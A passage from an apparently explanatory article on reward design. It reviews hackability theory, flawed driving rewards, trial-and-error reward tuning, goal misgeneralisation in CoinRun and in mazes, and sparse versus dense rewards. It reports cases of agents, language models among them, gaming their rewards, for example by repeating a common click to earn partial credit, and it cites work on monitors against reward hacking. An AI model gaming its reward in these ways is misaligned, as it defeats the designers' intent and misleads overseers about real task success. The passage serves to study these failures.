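| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

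A proxy can leave out one room here without harm, but not two. Even a proxy that covers every room can fail if it gives the kitchen too little weight.

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Looking only at policies that do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. But if the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that differ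 from the true reward.

The theorem applies to bare goals as well as detailed rewards. A reward of 1 for reaching the dock is a proxy if the designer also cares about the vase on the way. Adding a potential-based bonus does not change the ranking of policies, so it creates no new way to game the reward. The number of terms in a reward is thus a poor guide to whether it is safe.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on whether a higher proxy score could ever mean a worse result, however unlikely training is to find such a case. For a rough idea of how often training does, they cite Alexander Pan and colleagues, who deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw gaming in five.

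### Flaws in published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards used in 19 publications on training self-driving cars. At least 13 of the rewards encouraged particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

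Knox and colleagues examined ten of the publications closely. For nine, they could calculate the return for two trips, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre of a 10 km trip and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 20 makes the crash worth −15, which looks much safer. To see how safe, find the chance of success p at which driving is worth the same as staying parked:

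10p − 15(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.6

This reward still favours driving for a car that crashes on nearly 40% of its trips, or about once every 20 km. By the same measure, none of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk American aged 16 or 17 can manage. The most cautious of them would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.)

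A bare goal does even worse on this test, so these figures don't show that simpler rewards are better. If the car gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, crashing and staying parked all day both score 0, so any chance of arriving makes the trip worthwhile. The reward needs to include a realistic penalty for crashes, or the designer needs to limit them separately.

Knox and colleagues distinguish outcomes that people care about from guesses about how to achieve them. Collisions and fuel costs are outcomes, so they belong in the reward even though they sometimes conflict. If the weights are right, an agent that burns a little more fuel to avoid a collision improves the overall result. Staying near the centre of the lane is only a guess about how to drive well, and an agent can earn reward for it while driving worse.

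They evaluated the rewards without retraining the cars and found no spectacular loopholes in the behaviour the publications reported. This may be because all eight teams who described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the effects of tuning rewards by trial and error. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

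The test task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A reward that worked well with one learning algorithm could fail with another. One reward gave an average total of 232,055 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, with DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, so luck had exaggerated the gap, but it was still large. Changing only the discount factor also changed which rewards worked well. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by their results with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, and the two rankings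 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

They also tried 107 rewards with four algorithms. For two of the algorithms, none of them beat the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning then designed a reward for the task. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of the participants added to it. In 53% of cases, the final reward made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had rated how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

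Tuning the reward did not reliably help. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and chose one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

This is strong evidence that even trained people write faulty shaped rewards, though it comes from a single toy task where the plain reward was known to be correct and agents could learn from it alone. People also make mistakes when specifying bare goals. In a study by Rani and colleagues, participants included an intermediate step in the end state.

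### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

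They found the same kind of failure in three other tasks:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless |

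All of these rewards were bare goals or close to it. Leaving subgoals out of the reward doesn't prevent an agent from learning a bad one, and the agent that collected keys had in effect made up its own. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this partly because collecting keys happens more often than opening chests, so it gives more frequent feedback.

The yellow gem is a more debatable failure, because the agent could not tell from training whether the designer meant "line" or "yellow thing". *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a follow-up, notes that the agent is wrong only if the designer meant "line".

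An agent may go to the wrong place because it is pursuing the wrong goal or because it is incompetent. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues compared how well goal-seeking and a fixed set of reactions each explained an agent's path through a grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a path that wandered at random except when it crossed a memorised route.

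Different parts of a single agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward will follow. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers let the character pass through that wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, so the part that chooses actions had learned to move right, not to reach the wall.

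### Changing the training levels

A more detailed reward would probably not have fixed this. Suppose the CoinRun agent had also earned a reward for getting closer to the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so the agent would have earned practically the same rewards for moving right. The extra feedback would not have helped it tell which goal the designer meant. The dock robot has the same problem if the dock is always at the end of the longest corridor.

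It helps to train agents in situations where the two goals require different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of a level could learn to find them anywhere in the level.

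To add variety to the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

A few unusual levels may have little influence on training. If the coin is at the end in 98 of 100 levels, an agent that always runs right still collects about 98% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes training on regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that always runs right can miss the coin's entire reward in the two unusual levels, so training to reduce the largest regret has to improve its score on them.

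The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that comes close to the best average score, but not after training that comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned the wrong goal. Methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, though they didn't always reach the policy the proof requires.

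The agent can also learn from the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent went for the coin when it continued to learn in levels with the coin in other places, without any reward information there. This would help a robot that can explore a building before it starts work, but not one that has to succeed on its first attempt.

### Direct comparisons of sparse and dense rewards

In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to game because each shaping term adds something to exploit. They also accept that a model trained with a sparse reward can get the right answer for the wrong reasons. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the first claim.

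The clearest support comes from *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), which trained language models to do office tasks on web pages. At each step, the reward compared the model's action with a recorded correct one. The researchers tried three versions:

- **Exact match:** The model earned 1 for the right action on the right part of the page, and 0.1 if only the type of action was right.
- **Partial credit:** The model earned more the closer the text of its action was to the correct text.
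- **A mixture:** The type of action had to match exactly, and the details earned partial credit.

With partial credit, the average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6 and then fluctuated. The model had almost stopped writing reasoning and kept repeating the click that was most common in its prompts. With the mixture, the model kept writing actions after it should have stopped. Exact matching gave more stable training and better results.

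But the exact-match reward still came at every step and included a penalty of 0.9 for writing anything after the action. The experiment shows that a model can exploit credit for resemblance. It doesn't compare step-by-step rewards with a single reward at the end of the task.

*ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a system that turns questions into database queries, including a selector that picks the columns each query needs. A reward for picking exactly the right set improved the selector by 2.7 points. A dense reward, which gave credit for including needed columns and leaving out others, improved it by 0.8 points but made the whole system 1.5 points worse than before training. The selector may have gamed the dense reward, since it could earn credit for sets that looked reasonable but were incomplete. The paper suggests another explanation, that frequent rewards for the selector drowned out the sparser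 reward for writing correct queries.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also tried dense rewards while studying how a language model learns to game its training, but that experiment produced no clear results.

The danger of partial credit probably depends on what an agent must do to earn it. An agent can easily earn credit for resembling the right answer if one common answer resembles many others, but credit for real progress is harder to fake. Dense and sparse rewards are equally exposed if the loophole is in the final check. For example, a robot that can trigger the dock's contact sensor with a piece of foil gets the goal reward either way.

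Larger comparisons face the problem of deciding what counts as gaming. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. They mainly found that gaming depended significantly on both the reward's density and its agreement with the true objective, so the result is not about density alone. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes, and the study used its own automatic detectors for the rest. On the expert-labelled episodes, about 22% of the detectors' alarms were false, and the detectors missed about 18% of the real cases.

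### Which details reduce which failure

The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of bare goals and detailed rewards, because different kinds of detail have such different effects.

| Added detail | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes people care about, such as collisions | Less, if the weights are right | Probably no change if training situations stay the same |
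| Payments for a style of behaviour or for resembling the right answer | Often more | Not tested; the agent may learn the payment as its goal |
| Potential-based bonuses | No new loopholes in theory | Not tested |
| Penalties or limits for known exploits | Less, for the exploits on the list | Not tested; the agent may learn the limit wrongly too |
| More varied training situations | A wrong reward stays wrong | Less |

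Osei's penalty for covering dirt penalizes a known exploit. Learned judges of reasoning steps, which DeepSeek abandoned, are a riskier kind of detail because a model can learn to exploit them. A shield has an advantage over a learned limit because it can stop a collision even if the robot is heading for the wrong place.

The reward should account for every outcome that matters, and it should avoid rewarding the agent for how it reaches the goal unless those rewards are potential-based. Designers would often do better to vary the training situations than to make the reward denser.

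None of the studies above trains the same agent on the same task separately with a bare goal, an ordinary progress bonus and a potential-based bonus, then counts both failures. The comparisons of sparse and dense rewards tested for gaming, mostly in language models, while the coin and maze experiments never varied the density of the reward. CoinRun would be a good place to start, since it would need only a progress bonus and a second round of training.

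Such an experiment would also have to compare agents that are equally good at the training task. An agent that never finds the coin can't exploit its reward or learn the wrong goal, so a sparse reward could look safe only because the agent learned nothing from it.
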